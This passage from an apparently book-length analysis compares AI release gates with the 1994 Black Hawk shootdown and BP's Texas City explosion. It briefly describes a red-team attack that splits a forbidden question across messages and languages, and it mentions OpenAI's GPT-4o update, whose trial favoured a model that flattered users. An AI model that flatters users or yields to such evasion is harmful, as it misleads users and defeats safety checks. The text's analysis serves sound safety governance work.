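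| 9. Staged release | All other checks signed | Three days each at 1% and 10% of users | No confirmed dangerous answer; complaints up by no more than 20% | Release engineer; on-call safety lead | Automatic return to the old model | At each stage |

Several of these checks come from the cases above. The downtime limit in check 7 is an error budget, since 40 minutes in four weeks is about 0.1 per cent. Check 6 gives the testers' unease a fixed weight before anyone knows the result. It might have stopped the GPT-4o update, depending on how many testers objected, but OpenAI hasn't published that number. Check 8 is a drill because of cases like OpenAI's failed kill switch.

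The limit in check 3 has to be calculated, because a test can only sample the attacks that people might try. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a standard rule for when every attempt fails. If the attempts are independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is no higher than roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. After 400 failed attempts, the limit is 3/400, or 0.75 per cent, so the model passes.

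Suppose Larch scores 58 per cent on the biology test, so check 3 applies. The outside testers make their 400 attempts, and one works when a tester splits a forbidden question across eleven messages in two languages and gets a complete answer. The launch is set for Thursday. The product manager points out that one success in 400 is 0.25 per cent, only a quarter of the limit.

But the limit applies to the highest plausible true rate. With one success in 400, that is about 1.2 per cent, so Larch has not passed. Tan describes a similar result from a design study of part of an aircraft wing. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but the evidence that the calculation was accurate enough fell short of a standard set in advance, so the stress criteria did not pass and went to engineers for judgement. In the Larch gate, weak evidence instead leads to a hold and a retest.

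The product manager then suggests making 73 more attempts, because one success in 473 would be good enough to pass. The signer refuses, because even if the true success rate were exactly 1 per cent, which is too high, 73 more attempts would have a 48 per cent chance of producing no successes. The retest in the stop rule is much harder to pass by luck. At the same true rate, 500 new attempts would have less than a 1 per cent chance of producing no successes.

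The safeguards engineers spend four days retraining the classifier to read whole conversations instead of single messages. Because the classifier has changed, checks 1 and 4 expire as well. The share of harmless requests it blocks rises from 1.6 to 1.9 per cent, just within the 2 per cent limit. If the share had exceeded the limit, the product manager could have asked for a looser classifier, but loosening it would have reopened check 3.

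The testers make 500 new attempts and none works, which puts the upper limit at about 0.6 per cent. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because testers share tricks, so their attempts aren't fully independent. To allow for this, the company counts no more than ten attempts with any one technique. It also tells the on-call staff about the split-message attack so they can watch for variations after launch.

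The head of security testing still has to sign. Tan notes that a recorded acceptance doesn't establish that the work is correct, and the Copenhagen records were full of ticks for things nobody had said. So before signing, the head picks 20 of the 500 attempts at random and reruns them on the build that will ship. All 20 attempts fail, the head signs in the release software, and Larch goes to 1 per cent of users eight days late.

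## Military levels of command and the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

A release gate like Larch's controls one decision, made by people who work together and can ask each other questions. Armed forces have to turn a political aim into the daily actions of thousands of people in separate units, many of whom never meet. The US military has a detailed doctrine for doing this. It failed in one thoroughly investigated case on 14 April 1994, when two American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board.

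### How intent becomes an order

US doctrine divides war into three levels. At the strategic level, political leaders and senior commanders decide an operation's purpose and what resources to commit. At the operational level, the commander of a region or task force plans a campaign to achieve that purpose. At the tactical level, units fight battles and fly patrols. These levels describe kinds of decision, whereas echelons are the organisations in the chain of command, such as a brigade, a battalion or a company. Each echelon turns the orders it receives into orders for the one below.

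A standard operations order has five paragraphs, always in the same sequence:

- situation (the enemy, the ground and the friendly forces nearby)
- mission (who will do what, when, where and why)
- execution (the plan and each unit's tasks)
- sustainment (supplies, transport and medical care)
- command and signal (who is in charge, who takes over, and how to communicate)

The execution paragraph includes the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and intended end state. It helps people depart from the plan sensibly. Suppose a company has orders to hold a bridge until noon so that a refugee convoy can cross. If the convoy is an hour late, a captain who knows the purpose will stay, but one who was told only to hold until noon may leave.

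Mission command extends this idea to the whole army. The U.S. Army defined it in 2012 as using such orders to enable "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". The U.S. Army article *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* lists the seven principles of the 2019 revision as competence, trust, shared understanding, mission orders, commander's intent, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. In it, General Townsend admits that many soldiers find the idea "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders blamed years of mandatory training, which had left junior leaders few chances to lead.

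An order that covered everything would be far too long to use, so units keep standing procedures for recurring tasks, such as reporting a casualty. Subordinates also give the commander a confirmation brief immediately after receiving an order, explaining in their own words what they have to do and why. Once they have made their own plan, they explain how they will do it in a backbrief. These briefs can reveal misunderstandings that a list of people who had signed for the order would not, so the commander can correct them before anyone acts on them.

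### The dispute over the operational level

The operational level is a fairly recent addition to American doctrine, which previously tended to divide warfare into strategy and tactics (*It's Just Tactics*, Small Wars Journal). *Alien* (Kelly and Brennan, 2009) traces the level's arrival in the English-speaking world to a 1982 US Army field manual. The term "operational art", meaning the skilful management of that level, followed three years later.

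Kelly and Brennan, two Australian defence experts, think the new level appealed to American officers partly because it gave their profession its own territory. They object that it grew until it "devoured" strategy. According to War Room's *The Leavenworth Heresy?*, an Army War College article written ten years later, the effect they identified was to separate policymakers from military activity and exclude them from it, perhaps deliberately. If officers treat the campaign as their own business, politicians set an aim at the start and judge the result at the end, but have little say in the choices between. Kelly and Brennan would return campaign design to political leaders, supported by the whole state bureaucracy. They warn that the United States and its allies will otherwise have a "way of battle" rather than a "way of war".

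The case for operational art is mostly practical. Someone has to decide which battles to fight and in what order, and work out whether the fuel will arrive in time. A president has no time for this, and a squadron commander sees too little of the campaign. Jackson (2014), in *Surrogate*, replied to the critique under a subtitle in which operational art "adopted" strategy. The word suggests that strategy had been neglected, in which case politicians are partly to blame. *It's Just Tactics* takes a middle position, rejecting a separate operational level as a fiction that hinders operational art.

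Both sides agree that the middle-level work is necessary but disagree about who should control it. A middle level can link policy to action only if its staff pass changes down and report up what the units are really doing. In northern Iraq, the middle-level staff did neither reliably.

### One order on its way to the cockpit

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Iraqi army crushed a Kurdish uprising, and more than half a million Kurds fled. The United States and 12 other countries began a relief effort, Operation Provide Comfort, and banned Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel. Eflein's legal study, *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, describes the orders that turned this policy into daily flights. The table lists these orders by level of command, from the American headquarters for Europe, through the task force and its air component, to a fighter squadron.

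| Echelon | Document | What it added | What it contained about army helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Command | Operation orders 003 and 004 (1991) | Created the task force, and later withdrew its ground battalion and enlarged its air forces | Order 004 closed the ground headquarters responsible for coordinating them |
| Task force | Operation plan 91-7 (July 1991) | Who commanded whom, and the rules for using force | The ground commander was to coordinate their flights |
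| Air component | Airspace Control Order (December 1993) | Who entered the zone first, which radio frequency to use, what to report | Little beyond the altitudes that kept them clear of other aircraft |
| Air component, daily | Air Tasking Order | The day's flights, with times, frequencies and identification codes | Flying "as required" |
| Fighter squadron | Flow sheet, carried on the pilot's knee | The day's aircraft in a form a pilot could read in flight | Nothing |

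Each echelon added detail that the one below needed, as it should, but information about the helicopters was lost along the way. Their times were listed "as required", which was accurate because the crews responded to daily needs and often could not give a time in advance. The squadron then left that line off its flow sheet because it contained nothing useful, not because anyone had decided that fighter pilots should not know about friendly helicopters.

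The more serious mistake came earlier, when European Command issued order 004 in September 1991. The task force should have revised its plan to match, but Eflein quotes the investigators as finding no evidence that it did. The plan therefore left helicopter coordination to a commander who had gone home. The task force's operations officer was also responsible for matching helicopter flights with the available fighters, but did not know it.

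### The morning of 14 April

The most complete review of the shootdown is *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) by GAO, Congress's audit office, which checked the Air Force's investigation and interviewed more than 160 people. An AWACS, a radar aircraft with a crew of controllers, took off at 4:36 on the morning of the shootdown to watch over the day's flights. It carried the Airborne Command Element, an officer who acted as the "eyes and ears" of the air component's director of operations and could order fighters not to engage.

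Two army Black Hawks crossed into Iraq at 6:12, and their pilots reported this to the AWACS crew. The helicopters landed at Zakhu, just inside the border, and left at 6:54 with American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives on board. They were going much deeper into the zone than usual. Two F-15 fighters entered the zone at 7:20 to check for hostile aircraft. Their pilots did not know that friendly aircraft were ahead of them.

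At 7:22 the lead pilot reported a slow, low contact on his radar. The AWACS controller responsible for the zone replied "clean there", meaning he had nothing on his screen. To identify the contact, both pilots sent an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft should answer with a code, but neither got a lasting reply. When the lead pilot reported the contact again, the controller answered "hits there", which meant an ordinary radar return. The correct call was "paints there", because by then the AWACS was receiving friendly codes from the helicopters.

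The lead pilot flew past the helicopters in a valley at about 450 knots and looked at them for three or four seconds. He took them for Hinds, the Soviet-designed attack helicopters that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on stubs at their sides, which looked like a Hind's weapon mounts. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", meaning only that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as agreement. At 7:30, eight minutes after his first report, the lead pilot shot down one helicopter, and the wingman then shot down the other.

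The president of the Air Force's investigation board blamed the missing electronic reply partly on the helicopters' use of the wrong code. GAO found this mistaken. With the settings the lead pilot said he used for some of his attempts, the fighter should have displayed a reply regardless of the code. Nobody has established why it did not.

### Written rules and daily practice

The Airspace Control Order contained several rules that could have prevented the shootdown. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (Leveson, Allen and Storey) examines how each group had adapted the rules to its own work. The table combines its findings with those of GAO and Eflein.

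| Group | Written rule | What people did | Why it seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter crews | Fighters sweep the zone before anyone else enters | Flew to Zakhu before the sweep | They had an official exception for these frequent trips; nobody told the fighter pilots |
| Helicopter crews | Use the zone's radio frequency inside Iraq | Stayed on the frequency for the journey there | They lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios, and the task force commander understood this as a safety measure |
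| Helicopter crews | Change the identification code at the border | Kept the code for Turkey | This was routine, and nobody had told them it was wrong |
| AWACS crews | Check the secure identification code of every aircraft entering Iraq | Often left out helicopters | Many believed the rule did not apply to them |
| AWACS crews | Pass each aircraft to the zone's controller when it enters | Left helicopters with the previous controller | Helicopters usually stayed near the border, so two handovers seemed a waste of effort |
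| Fighter pilots | Report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element | Spoke only to the controller | The officer could hear them, and such reports may not have been common practice |

Most of these departures saved effort or solved a problem. The radio arrangement began as a precaution, but it would have worked only if the fighter pilots had switched off their anti-jamming mode. The Airspace Control Order required them to do so for several types of aircraft without the new radios, but it did not list the Black Hawk.

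The task force also had experienced staff fly with each new AWACS crew on its first mission, to teach the crew how things were really done. This crew was working together for the first time and had completed only one of the two required simulator sessions, with some members missing. During the flight, one of the experienced staff was taking a break in the galley, and another had gone to the rest area to read and nap. Their presence on board met the requirement on paper, much as a ticked checklist did in Copenhagen.

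The rules for using force also changed as instructors explained them to crews. The investigators found that some crews had an "oversimplified" understanding of them. Leveson and colleagues mention several considerations that were lost, including the difficulty of identifying an aircraft, safe conduct for defectors and the possibility that a lost or damaged aircraft had strayed into the zone. The evidence showed that both fighter pilots had read the Airspace Control Order. Having them explain the rules back might have shown how much they had absorbed.

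### Why no level saw the whole

Each person knew only part of what was happening. The helicopter crews knew where they were going but could not hear the fighters discussing them. The controller who had spoken to the crews knew they were in Iraq but thought they were still close to the border. When the crews left Zakhu, they had given their destination as "LIMA", a code word he did not recognise and did not look up. The zone's controller, who was talking to the fighters, had not been told about the helicopters.

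The AWACS radar lost the helicopters whenever they flew behind mountains. Another crew member noticed that their symbol was floating unattached on the screen and sent an electronic arrow to the senior director to ask about it. He did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds. The crew removed the symbol, which was the only visible reminder that friendly helicopters were in the zone. At his court martial, the senior director explained that they had assumed the helicopters had landed and did not want to send commanders on the ground an inaccurate picture.

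The surveillance staff and the controllers on the AWACS also disagreed about their duties. The surveillance staff thought they were responsible only for aircraft south of the 36th parallel, while the controllers thought the surveillance staff tracked every unknown aircraft. Air Force regulations supported the controllers, but in practice nobody was clearly responsible for an unknown aircraft north of the line.

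The task force commander was best placed to notice the gaps, and he observed operations himself. He flew as a passenger on the helicopters, where the AWACS seemed to be tracking him properly. He also flew F-16 fighters, saw helicopter schedules at their morning briefings, and concluded that every squadron had them. But the head of that F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the schedules, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet a helicopter. The F-15 squadron had not asked for them because its pilots never flew such missions. A manager who checks a procedure by visiting one team can make the same mistake, especially if that team is unusually careful.

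Formally, the air component had tactical control of both the fighters and the helicopters. According to Eflein, no part of the task force's staff exercised that control over the helicopters. In practice, the two chains of command therefore met only at the task force commander. This partly supports keeping a middle level, because a squadron commander could not have coordinated another service's helicopters and the president could not have coordinated a morning's flights. But creating that level did not ensure that anyone in it did the coordinating.

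Helicopter pilots had given a warning in October 1993, when they complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often and urgently asked for a way to talk to the fighters. Leveson and colleagues take this from a book by the mother of one of the victims, and note that the Black Hawks got new radios only after the shootdown.

### Practical drift

Scott Snook, an army officer and organisational researcher who had himself been a victim of friendly fire, wrote a book about the case called *Friendly Fire*. He called the process behind it practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". His account has four stages:

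1. **Design.** Planners write rules for an operation in which units depend closely on one another. They tend to plan for the worst case, so the rules are strict.
2. **Early use.** Units follow the rules, but on most days they hardly affect one another. Much of the required coordination seems pointless.
3. **Adaptation.** Each unit gradually replaces the written rules with habits that suit its own work. Since nothing goes wrong, newcomers learn the habits as the normal way to do the job.
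4. **Failure.** An unusual event makes the units depend on one another again. Each acts on its own habits while expecting everyone else to follow the written rules.

By the time of the shootdown, Provide Comfort crews had flown more than 50,000 hours in over 1,000 days without a major accident. Keeping helicopters with their original controller instead of handing them over saved work every day, and it was safe while they stayed near the border. On 14 April the helicopters flew far beyond the border, so the controller talking to the fighters needed information that a handover would have given him.

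A unit cannot easily detect drift by examining its own results, because its habits work. The danger comes when one unit's habits don't match another's assumptions. Somebody has to ask the fighter pilots what they expect of the helicopter crews, then watch what those crews do. An organisation could also look for rules that people break every day without consequences. Some of these will be unnecessary, and removing them would make it easier to enforce the rest.

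Fixes made after an accident can start the process again. After the shootdown, one assessment team made more than 40 recommendations, and another made 166 more in 1995. If some of the resulting rules were too burdensome for everyday use, crews would have had reason to start adapting them.

### Other explanations

Drift explains the actions of the helicopter crews and the controllers better than those of the fighter pilots. On about 7 April, an officer serving as Airborne Command Element ordered F-15 pilots to break off a chase because the Iraqi aircraft was outside the zone and he suspected a trap. They ignored several calls before obeying. That evening, some of them asked him whether he was a "combat player". The air component's director of operations then told the F-15 representative that the officer's word was final and that pilots must follow the Airspace Control Order. A week later,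 the two pilots in the shootdown fired without reporting to the Airborne Command Element on board.

Officials told GAO that F-15 pilots had a discipline problem, and that rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had the operation's only shootdown, made it worse. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. The task force commander thought that reporting up the chain would have slowed the F-15 pilots down and ruined their chance of a shootdown. The pilots did not need to hurry. The ground-based mission director calculated that the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and come back before the slow helicopters crossed the 36th parallel.

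Some of these officials had faced investigation themselves, so they had an interest in blaming the pilots. The commander had noticed the problem beforehand and had asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff, but a superior refused because none could be spared. One joined the staff after the shootdown.

The officer on the AWACS could also have stopped the engagement but did not. He had heard the pilots preparing to identify the helicopters, thought they had not yet committed to an attack, and expected them to ask for guidance. The pilots could reasonably assume that he was listening and would object if he saw a problem. Each side could therefore take the other's silence to mean that nothing needed to be done. A stop rule that depends on an objection is weak when events move this quickly. The Airspace Control Order was better designed, because a pilot's report would have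 made the officer consider whether to stop the engagement. Even so, GAO thought it hard to predict whether a direct report would have changed the outcome.

Leveson and colleagues put more weight on the command structure than on the people in it. They ask what should have prevented each kind of error at each level, and why it failed. They therefore reject one of Snook's explanations, that a broken computer terminal prevented a handover by separating two controllers who normally sat together. The controllers did not normally hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side, so reseating them together would have fixed little. The missing safeguard was a procedure for helicopters, with somebody checking that crews used it.

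Eflein argues instead that the rules for using force were too broad. Crews understood the rules to let them destroy any Iraqi military aircraft north of the 36th parallel once they had identified it, whatever it was doing. Lawyers call such rules status-based. A conduct-based rule would have required a hostile act or clear signs that one was coming. The helicopters were flying away from the Kurdish security zone at about 130 knots and neither fighter pilot felt threatened, so the pilots would have had no grounds to fire under such a rule, even if the helicopters had been Iraqi.

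This is a strong argument, because a conduct-based rule would have protected the helicopters even after everyone had misidentified them. But Iraqi forces had repeatedly tested the no-fly zone, and waiting for a hostile act could have given them time to get into position to attack. Leveson and colleagues, by contrast, describe the written rules as deliberately conservative, intended to slow down a confrontation. Both descriptions can be accurate if the written rules contained checks that were missing from the rules as the pilots remembered them.

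### Blame and repairs

The investigation board attributed the accident to a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force and ended with the pilots' errors. An Air Force task force later named two failures of individual performance: the AWACS crew had not given the pilots an accurate picture of the situation, and the pilots had misidentified their target. It concluded that the shootdown did not indicate a larger problem in the Air Force.

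The military examined the conduct of 14 officers. Only the AWACS senior director faced a court martial, which acquitted him. Both pilots received reprimands. In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing, the Air Force's chief of staff disqualified them from flying duties for three years. He also barred three members of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least three years. The threat of prosecution also made the evidence less reliable. The pilots' first accounts differed significantly from those they gave a week later, when they were under investigation.

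The fixes addressed both the organisation and individuals, and some were simple. Within a day, commanders began putting helicopter flight times on the daily order, which they could have done in 1991, and tightening the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters. Crews had to confirm by voice that their secure identification code worked before they entered the zone. The Black Hawks got white stripes on their rotor blades and radios that could reach the fighters. The Air Force recertified every AWACS crew and increased the number of crews from 28 to 40 by August 1996. The increase took more people and money, but it eased the pressure that had led the Air Force to send a half-prepared crew to Turkey.

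### The Pentagon's AI principles

The Defense Department has since had to turn a policy on AI into work for its project teams. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles, which say its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In June 2022 the department issued an implementation pathway that assigned tasks to particular offices, and in November 2023 its digital and AI office published a responsible AI toolkit that takes a team through questions and assessments at each stage of a project. The three documents are roughly a policy, a plan and a procedure.

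The toolkit was voluntary, so its publication is not evidence that teams used it. Completed forms would be somewhat better evidence, and the best evidence would be a project that a team had changed or stopped because of an answer on a form.

In January 2026 the department issued a new AI strategy that put speed first and directed officials to write permission for any lawful use into AI contracts. Unless somebody revises the lower documents to match, project teams will have to guess which of the older questions they must still answer. At the time of the 1994 shootdown, Plan 91-7 was still in force more than two and a half years after order 004 had removed the commander it relied on.

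## Corporate safety policy and the Texas City refinery explosion

Companies also pass rules down through several levels of management. In 2005, BP had a corporate safety policy, a standard for preventing major accidents, and written procedures for restarting refinery units. On 23 March that year, workers at its refinery in Texas City, near Houston, were restarting one unit when escaping fuel exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) conducted 370 interviews to find out why. Its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), traces the causes from the control room up to BP's board.

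### From London to the refinery

BP's main safety policy, Getting Health, Safety and the Environment Right, set 91 mandatory expectations for the head of each refinery. In May 2001, head office in London added a standard for process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. Personal safety means preventing accidents such as falls, which usually hurt one person at a time. Staff at Texas City compared the new standard with their existing programme and concluded that they didn't need to change anything.

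They could reach that conclusion easily because the standard gave them little to measure themselves against. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel, examined all five of BP's US refineries and found that BP did not effectively translate its corporate expectations into measurable criteria for managing the risk of major accidents. An AI company that promises to minimise risk "sufficiently" similarly gives its engineers little to measure their work against.

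### The start-up

The unit included a 170-foot tower that separated a flammable liquid into lighter and heavier parts. Its level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. The start-up procedure required operators to fill the tower to the middle of that span, then let liquid flow out to storage as more came in. The table compares the rules with what the CSB found.

| Rule | What people did | What the paperwork showed |
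|---|---|---|
| Test the critical alarms | A supervisor told the technicians there was no time to finish | The supervisor initialled the tests as complete |
| Correct unsafe conditions and provide enough staff | Went ahead with a faulty gauge and too few operators | A trainee initialled both steps on a supervisor's orders |
| Fill to 50 per cent of the gauge's range | Filled to 99 per cent | The night operator recorded no steps |
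| Let the heavy liquid flow to storage | Closed the valve | Nobody wrote down where the liquid should go |
| Clear non-essential people from the area | Left contractors in trailers beside the unit | Nobody carried out the required safety review |
| Keep the procedure up to date | Left recurring problems out of it | Managers certified it every year |

The false initials did more harm than blank boxes would have, because the next shift would have known from a blank box that nobody had tested the alarm.

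The night crew filled the tower and then stopped, which the procedure didn't cover. Their logbook entry read, "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." "Raff" was short for raffinate, the liquid in the tower. At a meeting the next morning, managers understood that the unit would not restart because the storage tanks seemed full, but nobody told the crew. The day operator then misunderstood a rushed instruction about the tanks and closed the valve that let the heavy liquid out. Liquid flowed into the tower for more than three hours while almost none came out.

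By 1:04 p.m. the liquid in the tower stood 158 feet high, while the gauge showed less than eight feet and falling. A backup alarm never sounded. The control system displayed the flow in and the flow out on separate screens, so the operator could not easily compare them. Ten minutes later the tower overflowed, and the liquid shot out of a tall stack open to the air. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. All the dead were contractors working in or near the trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum at the base of the stack.

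### Nineteen earlier start-ups

BP at first blamed the explosion on staff mistakes. In its interim findings, a company team blamed personnel failures before and during the start-up, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP blames personnel mistakes for refinery explosion* (2005). BP also stressed that the explosion would not have happened if the crew had followed the procedure.

That is probably true, but crews had rarely followed it. In 15 of the previous 19 start-ups, operators had filled the tower above the gauge's range, and in eight they had kept it there for more than an hour. They had a sensible reason, because if the level fell too low, the flow to a furnace could stop and the furnace could be damaged. Nobody had taught them that too high a level could be far more dangerous. This was practical drift, but unlike in the shootdown in Iraq, the refinery's computers had recorded every departure.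 Managers could have looked at the data, but engineers and supervisors told investigators that they hadn't known about the departures.

Managers also let staff mark any step "not applicable" and use another method without assessing the risk. A crew could therefore depart from the procedure without creating a record that looked like a violation.

BP had changed its view by December 2005, when its final report identified root causes in the company's systems, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006). This explanation was more useful because retraining the operators would have left the next crew with the same gauge, screens and open stack.

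### Budget decisions

In 1999, after BP merged with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, BP's chief executive set a target of cutting running costs by at least 25 per cent. The head of another refinery thought this was unsafe and refused to make the full cut. Texas City's managers came close to the target. They reduced spending on maintenance, inspection, fire drills and training courses, and the central training department eventually shrank from 28 people to eight. Capital spending to keep the plant safe and within the law fell by 45 per cent in one year.

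Late in 2004, BP's refining executives asked for another 25 per cent cut, this time in capital spending. The head of Texas City objected and got less than half of the money restored. The refinery had just had its best year ever, with more than $1 billion in profit.

The refinery's maintenance spending rose by 33 per cent in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns caused by neglected repairs.

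The stack is the clearest link between money and the explosion. In 2002, engineers proposed connecting it to a flare, which burns escaping vapour safely, but BP chose a cheaper option. Amoco had also passed up the chance in 1997, when it replaced the old equipment with something similar despite its own standard. Staffing is another link, because an earlier assessment had recommended two control-room operators for every start-up of this unit and only one was on duty that day.

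The two investigations addressed different questions about BP's spending. The CSB looked at the effect of the cuts and concluded that cost-cutting and pressure to produce had damaged process safety. The Baker panel, which was instructed in its charter not to assign blame, looked at the intention behind the cuts. It did not find enough information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to save costs. These findings are compatible, because a manager can weaken a safeguard without meaning to by setting the same savings target for every department.

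### What the injury rate measured

BP's executives mostly judged safety by the recordable injury rate, a standard figure in American industry:

injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 hours are roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year, so a refinery with 1,800 workers and 18 injuries has a rate of 1. Corroded pipes and broken alarms don't change that rate until somebody gets hurt. The official rate also leaves out deaths, while BP's own version counted a death the same as any other injury.

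In July 2004, two months after a contractor fell to his death, Texas City's managers reported their "best ever" injury rate to a visiting executive. But between 2002 and 2004, leaks and similar releases rose from 399 to 607, and the completion rate for tasks assigned in process safety reviews fell from 95 to 79 per cent.

The refinery's process safety manager noted that this share had fallen since 2003, when the company stopped counting it towards bonuses. Budgets were also tight in those years, so the bonus change was probably not the only cause. But the bonus did favour cutting costs over improving safety. Half of it depended on costs and a tenth on safety, and the only safety measure in 2003 and 2004 was the injury rate.

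BP's refining executives also considered intervening at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate had fallen. An AI company could make the same mistake if it judged safety by the number of blocked requests or completed training courses, since either figure can improve while a rare and much worse failure becomes more likely.

### How far the warnings travelled

Many warnings did reach senior people.

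| Date | Warning | Who received it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | A study found more than 80 leaks in two years and feared "a major site incident" | Refinery managers and executives in London | Repairs mostly to docks, tanks and utilities, not to the units that processed fuel |
| September 2003 | Auditors found the equipment in poor condition and safety work overdue | Site leaders; internal auditors in London reviewed the findings | More money in the 2005 budget, over a year later |
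| January 2005 | Consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and found exceptional fear of a catastrophe | Site leaders, then two vice-presidents | Praise for the refinery's progress |

On 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

Information also got lost near the bottom of the organization, where staff often reported nothing. Of eight earlier incidents involving the same stack, only two led to a safety investigation, and three did not appear in any BP database. According to the 2005 plan, people were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences.

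Each refinery head was supposed to send an annual safety report to the group's chief executive. In practice, the reports went to a vice-president's staff, who combined them into a summary. The summary the chief executive received for 2004 cited "real advancements" in safety but left out Texas City's three major accidents and three deaths that year. The Baker panel found that by this stage nobody presented the figures for individual refineries separately.

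The panel faulted the executives, finding that they had either not received the information about particular refineries or not responded to it effectively. The events of 2002 to 2005 suggest that both happened. A better reporting line would have helped with the accidents missing from the summary, but not much with the 2002 study, which had already reached London.

### The Baker panel and later reviews

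The panel had 11 members, including Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the systems analysis of the Black Hawk shootdown. It found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries, though some were much better run than others, and made ten recommendations. Among other things, it told BP to:

- define what it expected of managers at every level and hold them to it
- track leading indicators (such as whether inspections happen on time) as well as lagging ones (such as leaks)
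- audit whether its safety systems worked, and not only whether they met legal requirements
- hire an independent monitor, who would report to the board every year for at least five years

BP agreed to adopt all ten, as The Independent reported.

The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (March 2025) lists the results of its 26 recommendations, 25 of which it has closed. The oil industry now has a standard set of process safety indicators in four tiers, two of them suitable for public reporting. It also has guidelines that keep lightweight trailers out of dangerous areas and limit working hours. Some people in key roles at Texas City had worked 12-hour shifts for up to 39 days in a row.

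Closing a recommendation means that the recipient took acceptable action on it, which is weaker evidence than a fall in accidents. The CSB later investigated a fatal fire at the Toledo refinery, one of the five the panel had examined. In its report, the CSB again urged companies to learn from past incidents and cited the overflow of process vessels as an example of a recurring failure.

The CSB recommendation still open is that OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, require companies to review the safety effects of mergers, staff changes and budget cuts. BP already had a review process for changes to equipment and procedures, but generally did not use it for reorganisations. The same kind of review would apply easily to AI companies, for example to OpenAI's redistribution of its preparedness team's work in 2026.

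### Two kinds of decoupling

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal policies because governments, professions and the public expect them to. The policies bring legitimacy whether or not they help with the work. Since following them closely might interfere with the work, organisations keep policy separate from daily practice, avoid close inspection and trust that everyone is acting in good faith.

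Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added a second kind of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In this kind, people carry out the policy, but what they do has little connection with the goal. They thought it was becoming more common as outsiders demanded more evidence of compliance. An organisation that has to prove it is doing something tends to choose an activity that is easy to count.

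Both kinds of gap occurred at Texas City. The initials beside untested alarms show a gap between policy and practice, and the safety observation programme shows one between practice and goal. In 2004 staff recorded 48,000 observations of how people worked, and injuries fell, but the programme rarely looked at the equipment or systems meant to prevent explosions.

Meyer and Rowan's account fits less well in one respect. They expected organisations to avoid inspection, but BP inspected Texas City constantly and its auditors were often blunt. The problem was that managers could fully accept a finding without paying for the repair.

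AI companies have had both problems too. The missing model card for xAI's Grok 4, which Stelling and colleagues noted, is a gap between policy and practice, although outsiders can't tell whether xAI had promised to share its results to gain legitimacy. The user trial of OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows the other problem, because staff ran it as planned but the trial favoured a model that flattered people.

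The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Rerunning a few tests can show whether staff did the work, but it would not have exposed the problem with the GPT-4o trial. To catch that kind of failure, somebody has to ask what result the check would give if the model were dangerous, preferably by running the check on a model with a known fault.

### Coordination between departments

Policies can also fail because one department depends on another. Donald Sull, Rebecca Homkes and Charles Sull studied how companies carry out their strategies in *Why Strategy Execution Unravels* (2015), based on a survey of about 7,600 managers in 262 companies across 30 industries. Most companies were good at passing goals down the hierarchy. They were much worse at getting departments to work together:

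- 84 per cent of managers could rely on their boss and their own staff all or most of the time
- only 9 per cent could rely on colleagues in other departments all the time, and about half could do so most of the time
- managers were three times as likely to miss a commitment because of poor support from other units as because of their own team's failure

These are managers' opinions, and people may judge another department more harshly than their own. The survey was also about business strategy, so it cannot show that poor coordination causes accidents. But Texas City had a similar pattern. The control-room operator had no authority over the people who ran the storage tanks, the technicians who repaired the gauge or the managers who placed the trailers, even though the restart depended on all of them.

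An evaluation lead at an AI company also needs engineers to supply the right version of the model, security staff to provide an isolated computer, and product managers to set a launch date that leaves time to finish the evaluation. A procedure that gives the evaluation lead a deadline should therefore give these three groups earlier deadlines.

### The three lines model

The three lines model is a common way to divide responsibility for risk within a company. The first line consists of the people who do the work and manage its risks. The second consists of specialists who help the first line and challenge its decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

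The three lines of defence model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in which 75 per cent reported that their organisation followed the model. Schuett found no sign that the leading AI companies did. To apply it, he suggests a first line of research leads and product managers who are responsible for the risks of their own projects, with a single executive above them. Risk, legal and compliance staff would form the second line.

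The table applies his proposal to the release of Larch, the imaginary model with nine checks, and adds the nearest equivalents at BP.

| Line | Who, in Schuett's proposal | At the release of Larch | At BP |
|---|---|---|---|
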